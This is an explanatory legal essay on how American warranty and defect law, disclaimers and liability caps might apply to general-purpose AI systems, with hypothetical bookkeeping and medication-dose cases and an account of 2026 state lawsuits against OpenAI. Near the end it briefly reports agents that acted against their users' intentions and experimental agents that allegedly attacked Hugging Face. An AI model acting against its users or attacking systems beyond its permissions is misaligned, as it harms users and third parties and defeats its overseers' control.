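# Can warranty and defect law hold general-purpose AI systems to a standard of fitness?

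## What do warranty law and defect law ask of a product?

Someone who suffers a loss from a bad product can make the seller or manufacturer pay under two main bodies of law, warranty and product liability. A warranty is a promise about a product's quality, enforced under contract law, and a court deciding a warranty claim asks whether the product was as good as promised. Product liability belongs mostly to tort law, which covers wrongs that don't require a contract between the parties. In a product liability case, the court asks whether the product was defective, which roughly means more dangerous than it should have been.

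Both bodies of law developed around physical goods with known uses, such as coaches, cars and power tools. Companies now also sell general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems such as chatbots or agents that run on a large model, can do many kinds of task, and are not marketed mainly for any one of them. The company that trains the model is the developer. A company that builds a product or service on a model, or uses one in its business, is a deployer. Before a court can find that such a system fell short, it must decide what the system should have been fit for.

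American law separates contract from tort most sharply, so the distinction is easiest to learn there. EU and British law make a similar distinction. Their contract law requires conformity, which means that digital content must match both the contract and what a consumer may reasonably expect.

### A promise to the buyer

American warranties on goods come mostly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute. Every state has adopted much of the code, as Fortnow and Kim note in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. A seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods. The law also supplies implied warranties, which no one has to state.

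The most important implied warranty is merchantability. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-314* requires goods to be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used". The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know that the buyer has a special purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment. The official comment printed with the D.C. Code (1963) illustrates the difference with shoes. Shoes are ordinarily used for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer chose a particular pair for climbing mountains.

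A buyer who proves a breach does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The buyer gets the benefit of the bargain, which is enough money to make them as well off as if the product had worked. This includes lost profits if the seller could have foreseen them.

For a long time, an injured person usually had no claim without privity, meaning a contract with the party being sued. The case that set the pattern, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), concerned an English driver whose mail coach tipped over. The Postmaster General had bought the coach from one company and hired the drivers from another, so the driver had no contract with the coach's supplier, and he lost. The judges feared "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if outsiders could sue on other people's contracts, as Camero recounts in *Two Too Many* (2012). American courts adopted the rule and gradually dropped it for tort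 claims, but kept it for warranty claims, with a growing number of exceptions.

Those exceptions are now in section 2-318 of the UCC, which offers states three versions. Under the narrowest, the warranty covers the buyer's family, household and house guests, and only for bodily injury. The middle version covers anyone the seller could reasonably expect to use the product or be affected by it, also only for bodily injury. The widest covers the same people and, on Camero's reading, all their losses, including financial ones. As of 2012, 28 states had the narrowest version, six the middle one and eight the widest, and five had their own statutes that work much like the widest. A state's choice of version can decide a case. In Illinois, which has the narrowest, a parked Toyota caught fire and did $600,000 of damage to the owner's house. The insurer paid, sued Toyota for breach of warranty and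 lost, because an insurance company is not a family member and had suffered no bodily injury.

Whether a warranty covers workers hurt by something their employer bought matters for software that firms buy and staff use. Most states with the narrowest version of the section do not extend the warranty to these workers, as Fallick found in *Are Employees “A” O.K.?* (2005). Some courts do, relying on an official comment, reproduced in the D.C. Code, that describes the section as "neutral" about people it does not list. This is a generous reading, since the comment goes on to discuss resale. Florida's legislature added employees to the list.

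### A duty to strangers

Tort law dropped the privity requirement much earlier. *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), a New York Court of Appeals case, concerned a man whose car collapsed under him when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with the driver. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the fault, and that nobody had made one. The court had to decide whether Buick owed "a duty of care and vigilance to any one but the immediate purchaser", as quoted in Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo concluded that it did.

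Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would. The injured person has to prove the carelessness, which is hard to do from outside the factory.

Under strict liability, the injured person can skip that step and prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The landmark case, the Supreme Court of California's *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), involved a multi-purpose product. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a wood lathe. While he was using it as a lathe, the piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws. The jury awarded $65,000, and the manufacturer appealed on the ground that Greenman had given notice of his warranty claim too late. The court declined to decide the case on that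 issue. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the article injures someone. The court said that warranties protected the injured "fitfully at best", since Greenman could prove an express warranty only because he happened to have read the brochure.

Since then most of the argument has been about the word "defect". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, publishes summaries of the common law under the name Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them. Its 1965 text made sellers liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if the seller had taken all possible care. The vast majority of states took that up, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective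 Condition*, a chapter of a law school casebook. The 1998 text sorts defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit or batch from the maker's own intended design. One toaster leaves the factory with a loose wire.
- A design defect is a danger in the design itself, which every copy shares. The 1998 text looks for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whose absence leaves the product not reasonably safe.
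- A failure to warn is a defect that lies in missing or inadequate warnings or instructions.

Courts disagree on how to test whether a design is defective. Clune reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older test, which is based on what consumers expect. Gabison and Xian note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) that a design claim can look much like negligence even under strict liability, because a court that compares the design with the alternatives is close to judging how careful the maker was.

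Whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect affects what the plaintiff must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a case in the CALI chapter, a Texas jury had awarded $215,380 to a man whose pickup lurched out of control. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The jurors might therefore have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

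### When the only loss is money

A buyer whose product merely fails usually cannot get around the contract's terms by also suing in tort. Under the economic loss rule, purely financial loss from a product is normally a matter for contract. The majority version of the rule goes back to *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965), which the Supreme Court of California decided two years after the Shopsmith case. The court explained that strict liability was meant for "the distinct problem of physical injuries" and left the law of sales in place.

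The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest defence of the rule in *East River Steamship Corp. et al. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (1986). Turbines had broken down on oil supertankers, and the companies that chartered the ships sued the turbine maker for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. The tort claims failed because nobody was hurt and only the propulsion machinery was damaged. The court reasoned that a business can insure against a broken turbine and bargain over the warranty, paying less if it agrees to carry the risk. Contract law also limits the seller's liability to what it promised, to the party it dealt with, and for losses it could foresee. A tort duty to the whole public would let the charterers' customers sue over the delays, and then those customers' own customers, until contract law would "drown in a sea of tort". The decision binds only in maritime cases, but it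 follows the majority approach on land.

Several courts had accepted a decent argument on the other side. Tort law already allows recovery for some financial losses, such as wages lost because of a broken arm. On this argument, the maker of a dangerous product should not escape liability just because luck kept everyone safe. One of the tankers had lost its normal power in a severe storm, and an appeals judge would have allowed a claim for that "near miss". The U.S. Supreme Court refused, reasoning that a line based on degree of risk is too vague for manufacturers to plan around.

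The rule does not stop a plaintiff from recovering in tort for physical damage to "other property", a distinction that the U.S. Supreme Court took up again in *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co* (1997). It also does not bar every fraud claim. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana Corp* (2004), the Supreme Court of California let a helicopter maker sue a supplier in tort for providing false certificates of conformance.

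### What counts as the design of a model

A general-purpose model gets its behaviour in layers, which courts will have to examine because they are the nearest thing it has to a design. The first is training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjusts the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Fortnow and Kim contrast this with older translation programs, which relied on dictionaries and grammar rules. A trained model picks up its patterns from examples, and the developer has no specific task or industry in mind. The second layer is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples and graded answers so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests. The developer or a deployer then writes system instructions, which the model receives along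 with each user's messages (for instance, that it is an office assistant and should not give medical advice). Finally, separate programs called filters check inputs and outputs and block some of them. A bad answer can come from any of these layers or from the way they interact, and there is usually no line of code that an expert witness could identify as the defect.

Alignment means making a model behave as its developer and users intend and in ways that are safe for others. Developers do much of this through fine-tuning and add instructions and filters as further protection. Gabison and Xian note that misalignment remains hard to quantify, especially in highly capable, general-purpose systems. They add that users can never specify every situation in advance, because doing so would be impossibly costly, so every instruction leaves gaps for the system to fill. A court assessing how far a product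 fell short will face both problems.

### Fit for what?

Warranty and defect law are easy to apply to a toaster. The buyer can complain if it does not brown bread, and an injured person can complain if it gives shocks or starts a fire. The maker can write down both tests before selling any toasters. Even the Shopsmith, which combined three tools in one, had a short list of jobs drawn up by its maker.

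A system that people use for tax returns, computer code and questions about medicines has no such list. It would be of little use to a judge to define the system's purpose narrowly as producing plausible text on request, which it almost never fails to do, or as correctly answering whatever anyone asks, which it fails to do every day.

Defining what it means for an AI system to work was a problem before chatbots. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues rejected fitness for the intended use as a definition because some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality off a face. They rejected the vendor's performance claims because a vendor can choose specifications that do not solve the customer's problem, and they found the expectations of everyone concerned too broad. These definitions are close to the legal tests of implied warranty, express warranty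 and consumer expectations, respectively. Raji and colleagues instead catalogued failures from 283 reported cases. Many of their examples were systems with one job, such as flagging benefit fraud or screening tenants, so defining fitness for a general-purpose system should be harder still.

Fitness concerns whether a product is useful enough, and defect concerns whether it is safe enough. A toaster that never gets warm is unfit but safe. A product can also fail both standards. A car that accelerates by itself is dangerous and unfit for ordinary driving, which is why, as Camero observes, injured plaintiffs often plead every theory they have. The standards can also conflict. An assistant that refuses every question about medicines will not give anyone a wrong dose, but a buyer who wanted help with medicines may fairly say that it does not work.

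### The accounts and the dose

In an invented case, a small firm subscribes to a general assistant, which the developer sells for office work and everyday questions but not for any particular task. The firm tells the assistant to reconcile a year of invoices. The assistant overwrites correct entries with wrong ones, and the firm has to pay an accountant to rebuild the books. Some weeks later, an employee with a bad back asks the same assistant how much of a common painkiller she can safely take. It gives a figure that is too high, and she takes that amount and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

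The firm has a contract and has lost money, so its claim over the corrupted accounts seems at first to fall under warranty law. The employee physically injured by the wrong dose bought nothing, so that claim seems to fall under product liability instead, provided that a court treats software as a product.

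## What does a seller of AI promise under American warranty law?

The firm with the corrupted accounts has a contract, but a contract alone does not create the implied warranties. Those come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which applies to "transactions in goods", meaning, roughly, movable things. The drafters had products like grain and machinery in mind, and the firm bought online access to software. Its lawyer would first have to persuade a court that a subscription to an AI system is a sale of goods, or close enough to one, and this may be the hardest part of the case.

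### Is a subscription a sale of goods?

Most courts treat packaged software as goods, even though the customer usually gets a licence to use the program rather than owning it. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court compared a program to an orchestra's music, reasoning that the performance is not a good but a compact disc of it is. Downloading has made little difference. In *Rottner v. AVG Technologies* (2013), a federal judge in Massachusetts treated a downloaded PC tune-up program as goods.

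Custom software is harder to classify as goods under Article 2. An Indiana appeals court held in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986) that a company writing programs to order was selling its skill, much as a lawyer sells advice, so Article 2 did not apply. The company still lost, because the common law implied a promise to use the ordinary skill of its trade.

Many deals mix goods with services, and most courts classify them by their predominant purpose. The usual citation is *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), about a contract to supply and install bowling equipment. The federal appeals court contrasted hiring an artist to paint a picture, which is mainly a service, with buying a water heater and having it installed, which is mainly a sale. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), another appeals court applied the test to software for medical laboratories. It found that training, repairs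 and upgrades were incidental to the program, so Article 2 covered the whole deal.

A cloud service fits all this badly. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the user sends text and gets text back but never holds a copy of the program. A developer can argue that this is closer to hiring a bookkeeping service than to buying a ledger. A firm that subscribes could answer that it bought a standard product, the same for every subscriber, and that nobody at the developer exercised judgment on its behalf. That is a reasonable argument about what Article 2 ought to cover, but the word "goods" weighs against it. A company that pays for a copy of a model and runs it on its own machines has a much better claim, since its purchase looks like packaged software.

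The 2022 amendments to the code, which more than half the states had enacted by the end of 2025, do not solve this problem. They cover "hybrid transactions", single deals that combine a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a licence of something that is not goods. If the goods predominate, Article 2 governs the deal, though a court may still apply other law to the parts that are not a sale of goods. If the goods do not predominate, Article 2's rules about the goods still apply to them. A buyer of a smart speaker with an AI subscription would therefore keep the warranty on the speaker. A subscription sold alone includes no goods, so it is not a hybrid transaction.

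Courts can also apply Article 2 by analogy. The official comment to section 2-313 leaves room for this by disclaiming any intent to stop courts from recognising warranties outside sales contracts. But judges have been wary of doing so for services. In *Milau Associates v. North Avenue Development* (1977), a sprinkler pipe burst and soaked textiles in a warehouse. A jury found no negligence, and New York's highest court refused to add an implied warranty of fitness to what was mainly a contract for work. It explained that people who hire experts "cannot expect infallibility". Whether AI counts as a good or a service matters a lot to the buyer, because a service provider normally owes only reasonable care.

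In 2000 Virginia and Maryland adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which covers computer programs and contracts for access to someone else's system. It includes a warranty that a program is fit for the ordinary purposes of such programs. Its warranty for information is much weaker. A merchant promises only that the information is not inaccurate because of the merchant's own failure to take reasonable care, and makes that promise only to a customer with whom it has a special relationship of reliance. No other state has adopted the act, and a few passed laws to keep it from applying to their residents.

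Even a court that accepts the software as goods might not extend the warranty to its answers. In *Cardozo v. True* (1977), a woman fell ill after eating a raw root while following a recipe, and sued the shop that sold her the cookbook. A Florida appeals court held that the shop's implied warranty covered the physical book but not the recipes. A developer has far more control over what its model produces than a bookseller, who could hardly test every recipe in stock, but the decision shows how a court might separate the thing sold from the information it delivers. That distinction would fit the painkiller answer better than the accounts, where the system did not just provide information but also changed the firm's records.

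### When does marketing become a promise?

How a court classifies the software matters less for express warranties, because a company that makes a definite promise in a contract is normally bound by it under the common law too. Under section 2-313, a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact, making a promise, describing the goods, or showing the buyer a sample or model. The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. But the statement has to become "part of the basis of the bargain", and praise (which lawyers call puffery) or mere opinion does not count.

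Whether a claim counts as fact or puffery depends mostly on whether anyone could check it. In *Royal Business Machines v. Lorraine* (1980), the appeals court held that calling photocopiers high quality created no warranty, but that saying their upkeep would cost no more than half a cent a copy, or that they could not cause fires, could create one. Judges sometimes find a warranty in more general praise. In *Keith v. Buchanan* (1985), a California appeals court held that sales brochures describing a sailboat as very seaworthy had made an express warranty, because seaworthiness means something definite to boat buyers.

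ScaleFactor, an accounting start-up, made both sorts of claim. Raji and colleagues recount that it told small businesses its AI could replace their accountants, under the slogan "Because evenings are for families, not finance". No court would enforce the slogan, but the statement that software did the accounting was a factual claim that could be checked. Former employees said dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

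Benchmark scores, which measure performance on a fixed set of test questions, are the most exact statements that developers make about general-purpose AI systems. They are also easy to check, so they look like natural express warranties. But if a developer advertises a score of 95% on a set of bookkeeping problems, and the model did score 95%, the developer has kept its word even if the model mishandles the buyer's invoices. To claim a breach, the buyer would have to show that the advertisement presented the score as a forecast of performance on real work.

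An AI system's test scores can differ a good deal from its performance in real work. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English machine translation was as accurate as human translation. Raji and colleagues note that outside researchers found it fell short of human translators when tested on whole documents. A disappointed buyer would have some basis to sue over a claim of "human accuracy", but very little if the seller had claimed only an average score on a named set of sentences.

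Error rates are riskier for the seller than test scores, because they describe the product in use. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patient records, and advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and settled in 2024 with the company, which denied wrongdoing. The case concerned deceptive advertising, but the same figure in a sales contract would probably count as an express warranty.

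A buyer might treat a live demo or a free trial as the "sample or model" that section 2-313 mentions, and argue that the paid product must do as well. That argument is sound for wallpaper but weaker for a language model, which can give two different answers to the same request. One good answer in a demo is weak evidence of a promise about all the others. Apple faced a similar dispute when buyers complained that its voice assistant, Siri, did not work as it had in television advertisements. A federal judge in California finally dismissed the case in 2014, partly because the buyers could point to no promise that Siri would work every time.

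### Which ordinary purposes count?

The warranty of merchantability in section 2-314 arises whenever the seller is a merchant in goods of the kind sold, as an AI developer plainly is. But the warranty is part of a contract of sale, so people who use a free version may have trouble claiming it because they paid nothing.

Two of the statute's requirements matter most for AI. The goods must "pass without objection in the trade under the contract description", and they must be fit for their ordinary purposes. The first invites comparison with rival products. If every comparable model sometimes invents a legal citation, a developer can argue that the trade accepts this. The official comment partly supports that argument, because its standard is quality comparable to what is generally acceptable in that line of trade. This standard is lower than the average of the rival models, since half of them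 may be below average and still acceptable.

Goods must meet both requirements, however. A model could match all its rivals and still fail if the whole industry's products were unfit for a job people ordinarily give them. The wording also limits the developer's control over which purposes count, because ordinary purposes depend on how people use "such goods". A use that millions of customers adopt could become ordinary even if the developer never planned it.

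*Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995) is the best guide to whether a product must be fit for each common use or can pass by being good at most of them. The driver of a Ford Bronco II braked hard to avoid a deer, and the vehicle rolled over. Ford argued that the features that made it less stable, such as its high ground clearance, were there for off-road driving. But Ford's own marketing manual had described the vehicle as suitable for commuting and for city and suburban driving. The jury found no design defect under strict liability but did find a breach of the implied warranty. New York's highest court held that the two verdicts were consistent, because the jurors could think that the design's overall benefits outweighed its risks and also that the vehicle was not safe for the everyday driving Ford had sold it for.

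If courts applied *Denny* to AI, a developer could not excuse dangerous answers about medicines by showing that its system writes excellent emails, at least if it had also marketed the system for health questions. The analogy is limited because ordinary driving was one large and obvious use, while a general-purpose AI system has thousands of small ones. If a court counted them all, the warranty of merchantability would become a promise of competence at everything. A judge would more likely consider only uses that are both widespread and prominent in the marketing. *Denny* also concerned physical injury under New York law, and some other states do not separate warranty from strict liability as clearly.

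Even when merchantability covers a use, the product need not perform it as well as the buyer hoped. In *American Suzuki v. Superior Court* (1995), a California appeals court described merchantability as a minimum level of quality. That minimum can still require more than basic function. In *Isip v. Mercedes-Benz USA* (2007), Mercedes-Benz argued that a car is merchantable if it provides transportation. Another California court disagreed, reasoning that a car that smells, lurches, clanks and emits smoke is not fit for its purpose.

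Buyers also have to show a real failure, not just room for improvement. In *Birdsong v. Apple* (2009), iPod owners complained that the players were loud enough to damage hearing. The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their warranty claim because the players played music and the owners had not alleged that anyone had lost hearing. An AI buyer whose only complaint is that a newer model hallucinates less would probably lose for a similar reason.

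Price also matters, because the official comment treats the contract price as "an excellent index" of the seller's obligations. A firm paying for an expensive plan that the developer sells to finance departments can reasonably expect more than someone with a cheap personal subscription, even if both plans use the same underlying model. That seems fair as contract law, but it is odd to hold the same model to different standards of fitness depending on what the buyer paid.

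### When does the developer know the buyer's purpose?

Fitness for a particular purpose looks like a better match for a product with no fixed use, because the buyer's own purpose sets the standard. Section 2-315 requires that the seller have reason to know that purpose and that the buyer rely on the seller. Its official comment adds that the seller need not actually know the purpose if the circumstances should have made it clear.

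The classic computer case shows how sales talk can create warranties. In 1974, Chatlos Systems, a small manufacturer, bought a general business computer from National Cash Register, which had recommended it for payroll, inventory and other office functions. The seller got little more than payroll running. The courts found that it had breached both the express warranty and the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld damages of about $202,000 for a system that had cost about $46,000, because the buyer was entitled to the value of a computer that did what the seller had promised.

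*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that AI which does not work breaches both implied warranties, but that compensation is limited roughly to the value of the sale. The award in *Chatlos* shows that compensation can be higher, since the value of the promised product can be several times its price. The argument for breach holds for a tool that cannot do its one job, assuming that a court treats the tool as goods. It is weaker for general-purpose AI systems, because a chatbot usually does most of what people ask of it, and a buyer who simply signs up on a website has told the developer nothing about a special purpose.

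By contrast, a company that sells a vertical AI product, meaning one built for a single profession or industry such as policing or medicine, has reason to know roughly what buyers will do with it. Amazon sold its facial recognition product, Rekognition, to police. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran it at the default setting in 2018, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon's promotional material had used 80% or 85%, the advice to change the setting was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client did not know about it. Such a buyer could argue that it had left the choice of suitable settings to Amazon. A vertical product's ordinary purpose is often also the buyer's particular purpose, so the buyer may need only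 the warranty of merchantability.

A prompt fits section 2-315 less easily. A user who types "reconcile these invoices" has stated the exact purpose, and the developer's computers have received it. But the section depends on what the seller had reason to know "at the time of contracting", and the user's firm subscribed months earlier, so the prompt comes too late. A lawyer might argue that each renewal or purchase of extra usage is a new contract, made by a developer that already has the customer's records. A court might accept this argument for a large business customer with its own account manager. For ordinary subscribers, it would require treating stored text that no employee has read as a reason to know, and it would give developers an incentive to look at as little customer data as possible.

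A claim of fitness for a particular purpose can also fail because the buyer didn't rely on the seller's judgment. The sailboat buyer in *Keith v. Buchanan* won on his express warranty but lost on fitness for a particular purpose because he had relied on his own experience and advisers in choosing the boat. Many companies test several AI systems before picking one, which weakens any later claim that they relied on the developer's judgment.

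### The corrupted accounts under each promise

Suppose a court treats the firm's subscription as goods, and the seller has not disclaimed the warranties, although sellers often try to. The firm's best claim then depends on what the developer wrote on its sales page. The firm has an express warranty and a clear breach if the developer wrote that the assistant reconciles invoices accurately, but it has no claim under section 2-313 if the developer only called the assistant a brilliant colleague.

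The merchantability claim is more open. The developer sold the assistant for office work, which commonly includes bookkeeping, so the firm could use *Denny* to argue that bookkeeping is an ordinary purpose. The nature of the error also helps the firm, because businesses tolerate software that leaves some invoices unmatched for a person to check but would probably object to software that replaces correct entries with wrong ones. The developer would reply that careful users keep a backup and review the changes, and it might offer figures showing that such failures are rare. Older warranty cases barely address how rare failures must be for a product to be merchantable, because a faulty pump usually stays faulty, while this assistant might do the same job correctly on a second try.

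The claim of fitness for a particular purpose is the weakest, because the firm chose the product itself and described the task only afterwards. It would need evidence such as a call in which it explained its bookkeeping to the developer's sales staff and asked which plan would handle it.

Under any of these theories, the firm must also tell the seller about the breach within a reasonable time of discovering it, or lose its remedy. It should keep the logs, because it has to prove that the system, not an employee's unclear instruction, caused the errors in the entries.

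### Eight states sue over claims of safety

No American court appears to have ruled on a warranty claim about a generative AI system by early December 2026, but state governments have challenged developers' promises on other legal grounds. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They filed separately in their own state courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

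The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about a product that was in fact harmful. They also allege that it falsely presents ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", which is close to a promise of merchantability. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The last two closely resemble the cases of the painkiller dose and the spoiled accounts. The states also cite agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

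All eight suits rely on state consumer protection law, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026) lists some of the statutes. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas on its Consumer Protection Act, while Nebraska relies on three laws, which cover consumer protection, deceptive trade practices and the design of online services that children use. Bernard and Hendrix note that Montana's suit adds a claim under state privacy law.

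Privity does not stop these suits because the attorneys general are enforcing state statutes that ban deceptive practices, not suing on a contract. A state need not have bought anything from OpenAI, and it need not prove that ChatGPT is goods or that a particular customer read a particular claim before paying. Under the federal version of this law, which many state statutes resemble, Raji and colleagues explain that the government need only show that a material claim was misleading, without proving intent or that anyone was deceived. The details vary by state.

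OpenAI can still argue that "trustworthy and reliable" is puffery, because sellers say such things about almost anything and no reasonable person takes them as measurable facts. The states have a firmer claim when they allege that OpenAI misled people about whether ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, since a court can examine what testing took place. Some of the states' other evidence is more about the company than the product. Bernard and Hendrix mention OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. A buyer would struggle to turn either into a warranty about ChatGPT, but a state can argue that they added to a misleading impression of safety.

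OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states answer that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous.

Other states have sued OpenAI separately. Florida sued first, in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) of 1 June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has brought a consumer protection suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that its chatbot often gives harmful advice. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns experimental agents that attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in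 July 2026. California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Nobody had bought those models, so there was no sale to which a warranty could attach.

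## Can the seller's terms take that promise away?

The firm with the corrupted accounts has decent arguments under American warranty law, but only if the developer did not disclaim its warranties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclaim theirs, and American law mostly allows this. EU and British law mostly forbid such disclaimers when the buyer is a consumer (roughly, a person buying for purposes outside their work), but give businesses much less protection.

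### Disclaimers in capital letters

Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can remove an implied warranty in very few words. A written disclaimer of merchantability has to mention merchantability and be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose has to be conspicuous and in writing. The seller can usually remove both warranties by selling the product "as is". Lawyers put these clauses in capitals to make them conspicuous. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) introduces its disclaimer with the words "We are using ALL CAPS to explain this".

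A buyer can also lose a warranty by taking a free trial. If the buyer examined the goods before the contract, or refused to, section 2-316 removes any implied warranty against faults that the examination ought to have revealed. A developer could use this against a firm that tried the assistant for a month, at least if the error was common, but the argument is weak for an error that appears once in a thousand jobs.

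Express warranties are harder to remove. A court will try to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent, and if it can't, the promise survives. But the parol evidence rule often stops a buyer from relying on earlier statements that contradict a complete written contract. Fortnow and Kim explain that combining a no-warranty clause with a clause calling the written terms the entire agreement may in effect exclude an express warranty, and that OpenAI uses both. The firm should therefore have asked for the contract to state that the assistant reconciles invoices accurately.

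### Limits on what the buyer recovers

A seller can also leave a warranty in place but reduce what the buyer gets for a breach. Section 2-719 lets a contract restrict the buyer to a repair or a refund and exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the failure, such as lost profits. If a restricted remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer gets the code's ordinary remedies back. A court can also strike out an unconscionable (grossly unfair) exclusion of consequential damages.

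The usual example of a failed remedy is a seller who promises only repairs and never manages to make them. National Cash Register had limited its liability to Chatlos Systems in this way. A federal appeals court held in 1980 that the repair remedy had failed, but it still enforced a separate clause excluding consequential damages. In *RRX Industries*, the case about medical laboratory software, another appeals court allowed consequential damages as well, because the seller's default was so complete.

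Caps on damages are harder to overturn than repair clauses. In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a case uncomfortably close to the firm's position, a construction company used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The licence limited damages to the price of the software, and Washington's Supreme Court enforced the limit even though Timberline already knew about the bug.

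Under section 2-719, a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable unless the seller can show otherwise, but there is no such presumption for commercial losses. The presumption may not help the employee who took too much of the painkiller, because an assistant her employer bought for work may not count as consumer goods.

California law, which OpenAI and Anthropic choose for most of their customers, also bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury (Civil Code section 1668). In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied section 1668 to caps on damages as well as to full exemptions. The ruling still lets companies cap damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

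### Two statutes written for physical goods

Congress passed the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act in 1975, partly because manufacturers were issuing warranty cards that removed more rights than they gave. The act doesn't require anyone to offer a warranty. But if a company gives consumers a written warranty, or sells them a service contract within 90 days of the sale, it may not disclaim the implied warranties. At most it may limit how long they last. A cautious seller therefore has a reason to promise nothing in writing. The act also covers only "tangible personal property", which includes a smart speaker but almost certainly not a chatbot subscription.

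California's Song-Beverly Act is stricter about consumer goods sold at retail in the state. A manufacturer that gives an express warranty can't disclaim the implied ones. Anyone selling "as is" must attach a conspicuous notice to the goods. Fortnow and Kim quote the requirement that the notice say the goods come as is, the buyer bears the entire risk as to quality, and the buyer will pay for all necessary repairs. Because nobody can attach a notice to a chatbot, a consumer's lawyer might argue that developers cannot disclaim merchantability in California at all, but a judge is more likely to conclude that the legislature had physical products in mind.

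### What the developers' terms provide

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for individuals and businesses. The main terms for individuals outside Europe are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's consumer terms. The business terms are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025. All four provide the product "as is", disclaim the warranty of merchantability and exclude liability for consequential losses. They differ mainly in their liability caps and in where disputes are heard.

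| Terms | Most the customer can recover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 30 days |
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees | Arbitration |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | Arbitration |

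OpenAI's liability cap for business customers does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic has no such exception, and its cap covers negligence and strict product liability as well as contract claims. Both contracts keep their limits even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose, so both companies' lawyers clearly had section 2-719 in mind. A later version of OpenAI's agreement, dated January 2026, still excludes consequential damages, according to text quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas. The site's automated summary also reports the 12-month cap.

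Fortnow and Kim found in August 2023 that Google's general terms similarly disclaimed the two implied warranties and capped liability at $200 or the fees paid, whichever was greater.

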